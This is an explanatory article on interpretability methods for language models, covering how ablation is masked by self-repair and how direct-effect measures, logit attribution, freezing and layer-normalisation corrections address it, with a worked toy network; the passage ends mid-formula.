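# Direct-effect and path-level interventions in neural networks that compensate for ablation

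## How can a network hide the loss of a part?

Researchers use ablation to find out what a part of a neural network does. They disable the part, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. A large change suggests that the part matters for the behaviour under study, and a small change suggests that it doesn't. The second inference is unreliable in language models because, when one part is disabled, later parts often change their own output in ways that make up for much of the loss, and the model gives nearly the same answer. Researchers call this self-repair, compensation or the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads.

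Some experimental designs try to get around the problem by stopping later parts from responding, and others by altering a single connection and leaving the rest alone. They rely on a distinction from causal inference between a part's direct effect and its total effect. This distinction helps because a language model builds up its answer as a sum.

### How a transformer adds up its answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. If one token's logit is higher than another's by d, that token is e^d times as probable.

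The residual stream runs from the input to the logits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It holds one long vector at each token position, which starts as a numerical code for the token. Every layer reads that vector, computes something and adds the result back in. Because layers only add to the vector and never overwrite it, a layer can undo an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of their models did this.

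Each layer is either an attention layer or an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from the streams at other positions into the stream at the current one. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and passes the vector through a few thousand neurons. Because the outputs of the heads in a layer are added together, each head can be treated separately. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses the word "component" for anything that adds its output to the residual stream, whether a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

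At the end, the model normalises the vector at the last position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Layer normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its size. If that divisor were constant, the logit of any token would be an exact sum with one term per component, but it is not quite constant. Removing a component that pointed the same way as the rest shrinks both the vector and the divisor, which scales up the remaining components' contributions to the logits. The final normalisation can therefore slightly reduce the effect of an ablation even when no other component changes its output.

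### What to put in a component's place

A removed component leaves a gap in the sum, and something has to fill it. The choice matters more than one might expect.

Zero ablation replaces a part's output with zeros. The method is simple and still common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of how consistent and specific circuit explanations are, uses it for its main experiments, but also notes that zero is an arbitrary value inside a model and repeats the experiments with averages. Later layers may have come to depend on a head's usual output as a constant offset, which zero ablation removes along with the information.

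Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of texts, which keeps what is constant across the set and removes what varies. Resample ablation instead uses the component's output on one other text. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the component's output, then runs the Colosseum prompt and substitutes the saved output. The landmark changes, but the language of the prompt and the kind of fact needed to complete it stay the same, so the experimenter controls what information is removed. The results are noisy because they can differ considerably from one replacement text to the next, so *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) averages over 15 such texts.

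Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried. Spoofing is the harm the replacement value does by giving later layers wrong information, for instance by pointing to a different input or conflicting with what other components have written. To keep spoofing small, they search for the constant replacement value that leaves the ablated model performing best, and they call this optimal ablation. On a task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model often used in this research, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. Much of the damage measured in an ordinary ablation may therefore come from the replacement value rather than the loss of the component's information.

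Spoofing makes a component look more important than it is and self-repair makes it look less important, so the two errors can partly cancel in a single measurement. A better replacement value does not prevent self-repair, because later components still respond to the altered stream under all of these methods.

### The missing drop in GPT-2 small

The standard case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), an attempt to explain from end to end how GPT-2 small performs one narrow task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues built prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated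 one. The average over 100,000 prompts was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve heads each, and heads are usually labeled by layer and then number. Three heads near the end, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, raise the answer's logit the most. They attend mainly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to into the stream at the last position, so Wang and colleagues named them name movers. They also copy other names. In a test of the heads' weights on single names, the input name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to a name and lower its logit, so they are called negative name movers.

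To check for spare copies, Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once. They used mean ablation, taking the averages from sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names. Averages over the IOI sentences would have preserved what those sentences share, such as the fact that one name occurs twice. The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 logits, although removing the main copying heads should have eliminated most of the model's preference for "Mary".

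A second search, run with the name movers still removed, found that heads that had contributed slightly before the removal were now the main contributors to the answer. The negative name movers also lowered the answer's logit less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now raised it. Both changes raise the logit of "Mary", but only the first resembles other heads substituting for the removed ones.

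Wang and colleagues called eight of the newly active heads backup name movers. They selected them with a cut-off at 2% of the effect, which they describe as arbitrary, and only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. Rushing and Nanda add that on more general text, some of these heads move names in the intact model. "Backup" therefore describes what a head does on a given task rather than a type of head. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute even the idea that backups take over. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they argue that the compensating parts were already opposing the removed signal before the ablation.

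### Total, direct and indirect effects

An older example of the same problem comes from medicine. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) retells the case of a contraceptive pill that doctors suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, and the pill prevents pregnancy. A plain comparison of women who take the pill with women who don't combines the harmful effect with the protective one, so the pill could look harmless even if it directly causes clots. To isolate the direct effect, one has to ask how the pill would change the risk of clots if everything else, including pregnancy, stayed as it would have been without the pill.

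This is hard to measure in people, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. It is easy in a neural network, where an experimenter can run the same input repeatedly, read every internal value and hold any of them fixed. McGrath and colleagues therefore apply Pearl's definitions to language models. They use his do-notation, in which do(A = a′) means that the experimenter sets A to a′ regardless of what the network would have computed.

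Let Y(x) be the logit of interest on input x, A the component under test, and M all the other components, with values m(x) in the unaltered run. The total effect of changing A to a′ lets everything after A respond:

TE = Y(x | do(A = a′)) − Y(x)

This is what an ordinary ablation measures. The direct effect makes the same change but holds every other component at its original value:

DE = Y(x | do(A = a′, M = m(x))) − Y(x)

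Holding a component in place like this is called freezing. The indirect effect, in Pearl's version, swaps the roles. A keeps its original value a(x), while the other components move to the values m′ that they would take if A were altered:

IE = Y(x | do(A = a(x), M = m′)) − Y(x)

Pearl showed that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not necessarily in others. Transformers are far from linear, but their last step is a sum over components, so the direct and indirect effects of A add up to the total however the later components respond to A, except for what the final normalisation contributes.

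The meanings of "direct effect" and "indirect effect" depend on what the experimenter changes. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which brought these terms to language models, changes the input (the gender in a prompt) and treats a neuron or head as the mediator. The indirect effect is then the influence that flows through the head, and the direct effect is the influence that goes around it. In work on self-repair, the experimenter changes the head itself, so a head that writes straight to the output has a direct effect.

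Self-repair is the gap between the two measurements. Rushing and Nanda define it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the total effect of the ablation. They use "direct effect" for the component's own term in the sum that makes up the logit, so ΔDE, the change in that term, is what the formula further up calls DE. In their worked example a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, and the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The figure can also come out negative. For a head that was helping, a negative value means that later components did worse without it, and Rushing and Nanda count this as downstream breakage, a different thing from repair.

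### A network small enough to work by hand

A toy network with three components illustrates all of this. The input carries a signal u = 1, which component A writes into the stream. A later head B is a backup and writes 0.5 × (u − A), which is zero when A is intact. A later MLP layer E is an eraser and writes −0.3 × A, which cancels part of what A wrote. The logit of the answer is A + B + E, with no normalisation.

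| Run | A | B | E | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | |
| A set to 0, B and E respond | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 (total effect) |
| A set to 0, B and E frozen | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.0 (direct effect) |
| A kept at 1, B and E at the values they take without A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | +0.8 (indirect effect) |

An ordinary ablation of A gives −0.2, which makes A's contribution look small. With B and E frozen, the ablation gives −1.0, a loss five times as large. The difference, −0.2 − (−1.0) = 0.8, is the self-repair. B accounts for 0.5 of it, having risen from 0 to 0.5, and E accounts for the other 0.3 because it no longer contributes −0.3. Work on self-repair calls E's negative contribution in the intact network erasure and the disappearance of that contribution anti-erasure.

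The two contributions look the same in the total effect but mean different things. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with two extreme cases in which removing an earlier part leaves the output unchanged. In one, a later part cancels everything the earlier part writes, so the output is zero whether or not the earlier part is there. In the other, the earlier part is the whole source of the answer, but a later part supplies the full signal whenever the earlier one doesn't, so the output is correct either way.

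The split in a real model looks much like the one in the toy. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ran the IOI task on GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, and zeroed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name. The rest of the network restored 0.97 logits of the loss. Of that, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the answer and now suppressed it less, as E does in the toy. The net change in all the other heads and MLP layers, which corresponds to B, contributed another 0.51. The final normalisation accounts for the rest.

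How much of the loss a network makes up depends heavily on the model. Gupta and colleagues also compared Pythia models, which share their training data, at a point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model made up the entire loss and ended about 0.05 logits above where it had started, while the 12-billion-parameter model remained about 0.38 logits below its starting point. On this task, at least, ablation measures the heads' contribution fairly accurately in the larger model but is close to useless in the smaller one.

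Both figures for A are correct, but they measure different effects. A supplies 1.0 to the logit when the network runs normally, and the network would lose 0.2 if A were removed. Rushing and Nanda concede that with enough self-repair, it becomes unclear what the "true effect" of a component is. Explaining how GPT-2 small usually arrives at "Mary" requires the 1.0 figure. Predicting whether deleting a few heads would stop it from doing so requires the 0.2 figure, and using 1.0 instead would give a badly wrong answer.

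### Measuring a part and finding its backups

An experiment can aim to measure what a component contributes without letting compensation hide it, or to find the components that compensate. A design that works for one aim can be useless for the other.

For the first aim, freezing B and E works well in the toy network and gives A's full −1.0. In a transformer, the direct effect covers only part of this aim, because many components act through later ones and write little or nothing towards the answer themselves. For example, GPT-2 small has heads that steer the name movers away from "John" on the IOI task. Freezing everything after such a head removes both the compensation and the head's own contribution. Measuring that contribution properly requires letting the change through along some paths and blocking it along others.

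The second aim is harder than it looks because a good backup has no measurable effect in the intact network. B writes 0 there, so its direct effect is 0, and ablating it alone leaves the logit at 0.7. B's contribution appears only once A is ablated, when removing B as well lowers the logit from 0.5 to 0. Ablating both therefore lowers the logit by 0.7, while ablating A alone lowers it by 0.2 and ablating B alone doesn't change it. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such a pair to an OR gate, which stays on as long as either input is on. Corrupting one input at a time never turns it off, so a researcher who tests components singly may rule out both. Wang and colleagues found their backups only because they ablated all three name movers together and then searched again. They later based a formal test, completeness, on the same idea of removing parts and comparing what remains.

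The two aims can conflict within a single run, because freezing B at its original value of 0 makes the measurement of A correct but also makes B impossible to detect.

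## What does direct logit attribution measure?

An ordinary ablation understates A's contribution in the toy network because B and E respond to the ablation. Direct logit attribution avoids this by leaving the network intact. The experimenter runs the model once, saves what each component writes into the residual stream, and calculates how much each output adds to the answer's logit. B does not compensate in that run because A is still active, so the method attributes the full 1.0 to A.

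Direct logit attribution applies the unembedding matrix to one component's output at a time. It is related to the logit lens, a 2020 technique that applies the same matrix to the residual stream partway through the model to see which token already has the highest logit.

### One term per component

Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the vectors that the components write at the last position, together with the vector that the token started with. The final residual stream is their sum. The model divides this sum by a measure of its size, σ, rescales each coordinate by a learned factor G, and takes the dot product with w, the answer's direction in the unembedding matrix:

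logit = (c₁ + c₂ + …) · Gw / σ

If σ keeps the value it had in this run, the logit splits into one term per component:

attribution of cᵢ = cᵢ · Gw / σ

A component that writes in the answer's direction gets a positive score, and one that writes against it gets a negative score. In the toy network, A scores 1, B scores 0 and E scores −0.3, and these scores add up to the logit of 0.7. To explain a logit difference, such as the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", one replaces w with the difference between the two names' directions.

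Apart from its sign, this term is the component's direct effect under zero ablation. Suppose the experimenter swaps cᵢ for another vector c′ and freezes all the other components. Their terms are the same before and after the swap, so they cancel:

DE = c′ · Gw / σ − cᵢ · Gw / σ

Zero ablation sets c′ to zero, so the direct effect is minus the attribution, as with A's attribution of 1.0 and direct effect of −1.0. Resample ablation leaves an extra term, which is the amount the replacement output adds to the answer's logit. McGrath and colleagues argue that this amount is usually negligible if the replacement comes from a well-chosen prompt. For example, on a prompt about Alice and Tom, a name mover writes one of their names, which adds little to the logit for "Mary". The term is not negligible for a component that writes much the same thing on every prompt, because the replacement adds about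 as much to the answer's logit as the original did.

An attention head's score can be split further into one term per position, because the head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. On the IOI task, one could then measure separately what a name mover copies from "Mary" and from "John". *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up such terms over stretches of a prompt to compare how much two sources of input contribute to the next token.

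Positive and negative scores largely cancel. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) scored single neurons and single attention channels (a head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels) in 18 models. The contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total. In a model that Oskin trained on the GPT-2 small design, a typical prediction needed 53 components to reach 90% of the net contribution, but 23,971 when every contribution was counted by its absolute size. Saying that a component supplies 5% of an answer therefore means little without specifying which total the percentage refers to.

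The split is exact only while σ stays fixed, and removing a component changes σ. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error. They subtracted each head's output from GPT-2 small's final residual stream, recomputed the normalisation, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's attribution. The average gap was 49% of the average direct effect. In a copy of the model they had fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation, the gap was zero.

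The 49% probably overstates the problem for a task like IOI. Baroni and colleagues scored one raw logit at a time, and GPT-2's raw logits are far from zero (Oskin gives about −78 for the predicted token). Slightly rescaling the whole vector can therefore change all of these logits a lot without changing which token has the highest one. Oskin recommends measuring the gap between the answer's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens, because a shift common to every logit cancels out. Such a shift also cancels out of the logit difference that Wang and colleagues used.

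### Attribution against ablation in Chinchilla 7B

If attribution and ablation both measure how much a component matters, their results should roughly agree. McGrath and colleagues compared them in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, each combining a subject with a relation, such as "Honus Wagner" with "professionally plays the sport of". For each attention and MLP layer, they computed the attribution to the logit of the model's top token at the last position. They then ablated the layer by substituting values from other prompts and measured the change in that logit.

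For most prompts and layers, direct logit attribution showed a larger effect than ablation, and outside the late layers the two measures correlated poorly. The researchers had expected ablation to show the larger effect, because it removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it.

Some of this mismatch has nothing to do with compensation. Ablating an early layer has a large total effect even though the layer's attribution is close to zero, because later layers use its output. To find out what happened in the other cases, McGrath and colleagues recomputed the attributions in the ablated network. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. The other attention layers' contributions hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers, which had been lowering the top token's logit, now lowered it less.

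McGrath and colleagues add up these changes into a compensatory effect:

CE = sum over later layers of (attribution after the ablation − attribution before)

In the toy network CE is 0.8, the same as the self-repair, because no normalisation gets in the way.

For each ablated layer in Chinchilla, McGrath and colleagues then plotted the layer's direct effect on each prompt against the compensation that followed, and fitted a straight line. The fit was tightest at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance, so layer 23's direct effect on a prompt predicts fairly accurately how strongly the later layers will respond to its removal. The slope of the line gives the share of the direct effect that is restored. It was below 1 at every layer past the thirteenth, and in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the network restored roughly 70% of the lost logit. The toy network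 restores a similar share, 80% of what A contributed.

At layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that suppressed the answer less. The 92% therefore mostly reflects components like E and provides little evidence about backups like B. Attention layers accounted for more of the response when the ablated layer came earlier. The study also treats each layer as a single unit, so a layer's score may combine heads with opposing effects.

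Oskin made a similar comparison with much smaller components. Because attributions add up, the total for a set of components is exactly how much the answer's logit should fall when they are removed, if nothing else responds. Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 highest-scoring neurons and attention channels together, and the logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the predicted amount. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair in the remaining components.

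The share of a prediction attributed to a single component correlated at 0.60 with how much deleting that component lowered the prediction. Deleting a component with less than 5% of the attribution lowered the prediction by about a third of a logit on average, while deleting one with more than 15% lowered it by over two logits. Attribution is thus a reasonable guide to which of these components matter more, but a poor guide to how large the effect of deleting them would be.

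### Writing that never reaches the answer

Direct logit attribution counts everything a component wrote, even if a later component erased it. In the toy network, A scores 1.0, although E removes 0.3 of that. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a much more extreme case in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer.

They tracked the output of one head in the first layer, L0H2, with a quantity called the projection ratio:

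PR(a, b) = a · b / |b|²

Here b is the head's output and a is the residual stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means all of the output is still there, and a ratio of 0 means nothing is left in that direction. On 300 samples of training text, the ratio stayed near 1 until the end of the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of the third layer. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed about 91% of its output.

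Heads might write in opposite directions by coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues tested for a causal link. They subtracted L0H2's output from the values that the erasing heads copy, but left it in the residual stream for everything else. Most of the erasure stopped, and the ratio after the third layer's heads was 0.91 instead of 0.12. The erasing heads had been reading L0H2's output and writing its negative.

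This erasure distorts the attributions. Janiak and colleagues took the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 text samples and computed how much L0H2 contributed to the logit difference between them. They did the same for the part of the erasing heads' output that depended on L0H2. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

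Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts on which L0H2 seems to matter. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", after which the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits. Direct logit attribution assigns part of that preference to L0H2. They then gave the head unrelated text as its input, using 300 different passages, and its score stayed the same, so the head favoured "bottom" whether or not the text mentioned a cupboard. When they did this to four other high-scoring heads, the scores changed sharply.

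Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these predictions. Whether it has a direct effect in Pearl's sense depends on what replaces its output. Under zero ablation with everything else frozen, the direct effect is as large as the attribution, because the frozen erasing heads still subtract the output that was removed. Under resample ablation it is close to zero, because the replacement pushes towards "bottom" just as hard. For components like L0H2, the extra term in the formula for DE cannot be ignored. The attribution is calculated correctly, but it describes a network in which L0H2's output is missing and the erasing heads still subtract it, which never happens in an ordinary run.

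The evidence for near-total erasure comes from one head in one small model. Janiak and colleagues recommend comparing prompts that have different correct answers, so that a constant push towards one token averages out. The IOI prompts do this to some extent, since the names are random and a head that always favoured "Mary" would favour the wrong answer about as often as the right one. Janiak and colleagues also recommend combining attribution with activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run into another and lets the rest of the model respond. This captures the indirect effects that attribution omits, but it also lets backups respond again.

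### Effects that pass through later components

Direct logit attribution gives little or no credit to a component that works only by changing what later components do. The answer's logit is computed from the residual stream at the last position, so anything written at an earlier position needs an attention head to carry it there, as McGrath and colleagues point out. On the IOI prompt, a head that writes only at the second "John" therefore has an attribution of exactly zero, however much the model depends on it. The heads that steer the name movers away from "John" also get little credit, because the attribution counts only what they write in the direction of the names themselves.

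The distortion is larger for components far from the output. A later head can amplify or cancel what an earlier one wrote, and cancelling can even give the attribution the opposite sign to the true effect. A later MLP layer can also turn an output unrelated to the answer's direction into one that points along it. Late components have fewer layers after them, so their scores tend to be larger. In Oskin's model, the later half of the network received about twice as much attribution as the earlier half. But removing the 16 highest-scoring components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

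In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) tested how useful attribution is despite these gaps. They looked for heads that retrieve a fact from a long text when the question and the relevant passage share no wording. They scored each head by its attribution from the passage minus its attribution from a comparable amount of other text. In Qwen3-8B, the 50 highest-scoring heads were essential as a group. Mean-ablating them reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to zero, while ablating random heads left it between 0.36 and 0.40.

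The subtraction was important because some heads made equally large contributions to the answer's logit but drew them mainly from text outside the passage. Removing those heads did almost no damage, so a large attribution does not prove that a head is doing the task.

Gema and colleagues also ranked heads one at a time by activation patching. They copied a head's output from a run with the passage into a run without it, and measured how much the answer's logit rose relative to its strongest rival's. The top ten heads by patching and the top ten by attribution had only two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. In Gemma-3-12B, several heads in the first layer ranked highly by attribution but not by patching. Later layers might undo what these heads write, as happens to L0H2. Alternatively, parallel components might compensate for any single head, in which case attribution is right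 and patching misses real contributions. Gema and colleagues could not tell which explanation holds, so the small overlap alone does not count against attribution.

The tuned lens is one attempt to correct this. It replaces the plain unembedding step with a separate map for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output from the residual stream at that layer. The map can account for linear changes made by later layers, but it misses outputs that become relevant only after a later MLP layer transforms them. In Gemma-3-27B, the tuned lens identified two heads in layer 11 that plain attribution had ranked too low to notice. However, ablating its top-ranked heads did less damage than ablating those ranked highest by plain attribution, and the tuned lens helped only when Gema and colleagues ablated many heads.

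*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies attribution to individual links within a model, measuring how much one small part, which it calls a subcomponent, contributes to another instead of to the logits. It calculates this by multiplying the first subcomponent's activation by a gradient, the rate at which the second's activation changes when the first's does. An ordinary gradient includes every route between the two, so the method blocks the gradient at all other subcomponents to keep only the direct link.

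Oskin follows links backwards from the answer, first to the components that write to it directly, then to the components that feed those, and so on until there are no new ones to add. On a typical prediction, this expanded the set from 53 direct contributors to 736 components, 1.6% of the model. Removing the full set changed 98% of predictions, compared with 9% for a random set of the same size. Plain attribution misses some of the added components because they affect the answer only through others.

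### A silent backup scores zero

In the intact toy network, B scores 0, as an irrelevant component would, and it scores 0.5 only after A is removed. Oskin's backward search would not find B either, because it starts from components that contribute to the answer and works back to their inputs. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small have small, nonzero scores, but those scores don't indicate how much the heads will contribute when the name movers are removed.

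Comparing attributions before and after an ablation reveals a backup, which is how McGrath and colleagues noticed attention layer 20. The comparison also distinguishes B, whose score rises from zero, from E, whose negative score disappears. Ahmad and colleagues note that researchers often identify opposing components like E by the sign of their attribution in the intact run. That single score does not show how the opposition changes as A's signal weakens.

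The experimenter still has to decide what to ablate first. In the toy network, A is the obvious choice because it scores 1.0. In a real model, the highest score may belong to a head like L0H2, whose output mostly disappears before the end of the network. A component with a backup may also work at another position and so score zero itself.

Applying attribution to single links could in principle find B without any ablation. B writes 0.5 × (u − A), so the signal contributes +0.5 and A contributes −0.5. These cancel, making B's output zero, but each link still has a nonzero score. This works because B responds in proportion to any change in A. If B stayed off until A had lost most of its signal, a small change in A would not affect B, and the gradient between them in the intact network would be zero.

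## What does freezing later activations stop, and what gets through?

Freezing every later component gives the same figure for A as direct logit attribution. Freezing takes an extra run, but the experimenter can choose which responses to block and so measure how much each one changes the result.

### Choosing what to freeze

The experimenter first runs the model on a prompt without changing anything and saves the output of every component at every position. In a second run on the same prompt, the experimenter replaces A's output and overwrites the output of each frozen component with its saved output. The remaining components run as usual, but they read a residual stream that combines the change to A with outputs from the first run.

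In the toy network, B is a head and E is an MLP layer, so freezing only the heads gives a different answer from freezing heads and MLP layers together:

| Frozen | A | B | E | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Heads only (B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| MLP layers only (E) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Heads and MLP layers | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.0 |

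Freezing B increases the loss by 0.5 compared with an ordinary ablation, and freezing E increases it by 0.3. These are the amounts that B and E had restored. They can be added because neither component receives the other's output. If E also received B's output, freezing B would change E's response, and the amount attributed to each would depend on which one the experimenter froze first.

An experimenter can also freeze only a head's attention pattern, the weights it gives to the positions it reads from. The head then attends to the same positions, but the information it copies from them can change. If B compensates by attending to "Mary" once A is gone, freezing its pattern keeps B at 0 and the loss is 0.7. If B always attends to the same place and only the information there changes, B still responds and the loss is 0.2. E has no attention pattern, so it responds in both cases.

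Gupta and colleagues show how much the choice matters in real models. On IOI prompts, they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove between 0.8 and 0.9 logits of direct contribution. They repeated the ablation with the main backup heads frozen at the last position, then with two heads that suppress the answer also frozen. The table gives the loss in the logit difference for three of their six Pythia models. A negative loss means the logit difference in favor of the right name grew after the ablation.

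| Model | Contribution removed | Loss, nothing frozen | Loss, backups frozen | Loss, backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, freezing the backups makes little difference. Most of the loss appears only once the suppressors can no longer weaken, and it is then close to the contribution removed. In the 2.8B model, the loss with both groups frozen is twice the contribution removed, so blocking compensation cannot fully explain it. The other heads and the MLP layers could still respond, and together they must have added to the loss. Gupta and colleagues counted a head as a backup only if its response helped, so any harmful responses continued.

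Freezing can also reveal responses that comparing attributions misses. In the 12B model, the direct contributions of the responding heads rose by only 0.07 logits in total, yet freezing the selected backups increased the loss by 0.30. The backup list had 34 heads in that model but only one in the 1B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that increases in some heads may cancel decreases in others, but they did not test this.

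### The leak through layer normalisation

Freezing every head and MLP layer after an ablated head still lets the divisor in the final normalisation change with the size of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda compared freezing everything downstream of the ablated head with freezing everything except this divisor. Letting the divisor change restored a significant part of the lost logit. They had expected heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair.

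Their formula follows from the sum that makes up the logit. Let r be the final residual stream, L the answer's direction, S the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it. If the head's output changes by ΔH and all other outputs stay fixed, then

logit before = r · L / S

logit after = (r + ΔH) · L / S′

Rushing and Nanda calculate direct effects with the original divisor, so ΔDE = ΔH · L / S. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

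Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The first term is the change from rescaling the original logit, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution, also slightly rescaled. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no component reacted to the ablation.

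A 2% change in the divisor matters this much because it applies to the whole logit, which is twenty times as large as the head's contribution. With the same logit and the same change in the divisor, removing a head that contributed less than about 0.2 would raise the logit, so the head would appear harmful.

Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even when the head had been contributing positively. Pythia models run a layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after a head in the last layer. Only the normalisation could have caused the increase.

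The leak hides damage when the ablation shrinks the residual stream, which makes S/S′ greater than 1. Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for head 11.2, another last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of 1 million training-text tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% of those tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

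To estimate how common self-repair through the normalisation is across models, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the remaining self-repair to the normalisation. On each head's top 2% of tokens, this remainder averaged around 30% of the head's direct effect in many layers. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100% because some were extreme.

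The paper describes the 30% as a sign that the effect exists, not a precise measurement. Because of the cap, it could also mean that the normalisation restores more than the head's entire direct effect on about 30% of tokens. The paper sometimes calls the figure a share of self-repair, but it is a share of the direct effect.

The leak is smaller when the experimenter measures the difference between two logits, because the first term then scales with that difference. For GPT-2 small's average IOI logit difference of 3.56, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.07 logits. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues found that normalisation restored at most 0.21 logits, regardless of how many heads they ablated. When they ablated more than about 140 heads, it slightly increased the loss.

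Experimenters can stop the leak by freezing the divisor too, as direct logit attribution does. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to gradients in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. They treat the divisor as a constant when calculating the gradient, because an ordinary gradient includes the change in the divisor, which makes components look less important.

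Baroni and colleagues made copies of every size of GPT-2 without normalisation, which predict slightly less accurately than the originals. These copies have no leak, but they may not work in exactly the same way as the originals.

In the example, freezing the divisor gives the head's full contribution of 0.5, but a deployed model without the head would rescale its output and lose only 0.31.

### Freezing in attribution graphs

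Researchers now also freeze parts of a model to make the rest simple enough to trace. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses attribution graphs to show how a model arrived at its next token on one prompt. The nodes are mostly features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as "sport" or "the name Michael Jordan". The edges show how much one feature contributes to another or to the answer's logit.

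The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers with only a few features active at a time. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues substitute these features for the MLP layers and add the transcoder's errors back as constants. They also freeze all attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original model.

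These choices remove the steps that would make the effects between features non-linear. With a fixed pattern and a fixed divisor, a head adds up information from other positions in fixed proportions and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, so doubling its input doubles its output. The transcoder bridges the non-linear steps inside the MLP layers. The total input to a feature t is therefore a plain sum over earlier nodes, and each earlier feature s contributes

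A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

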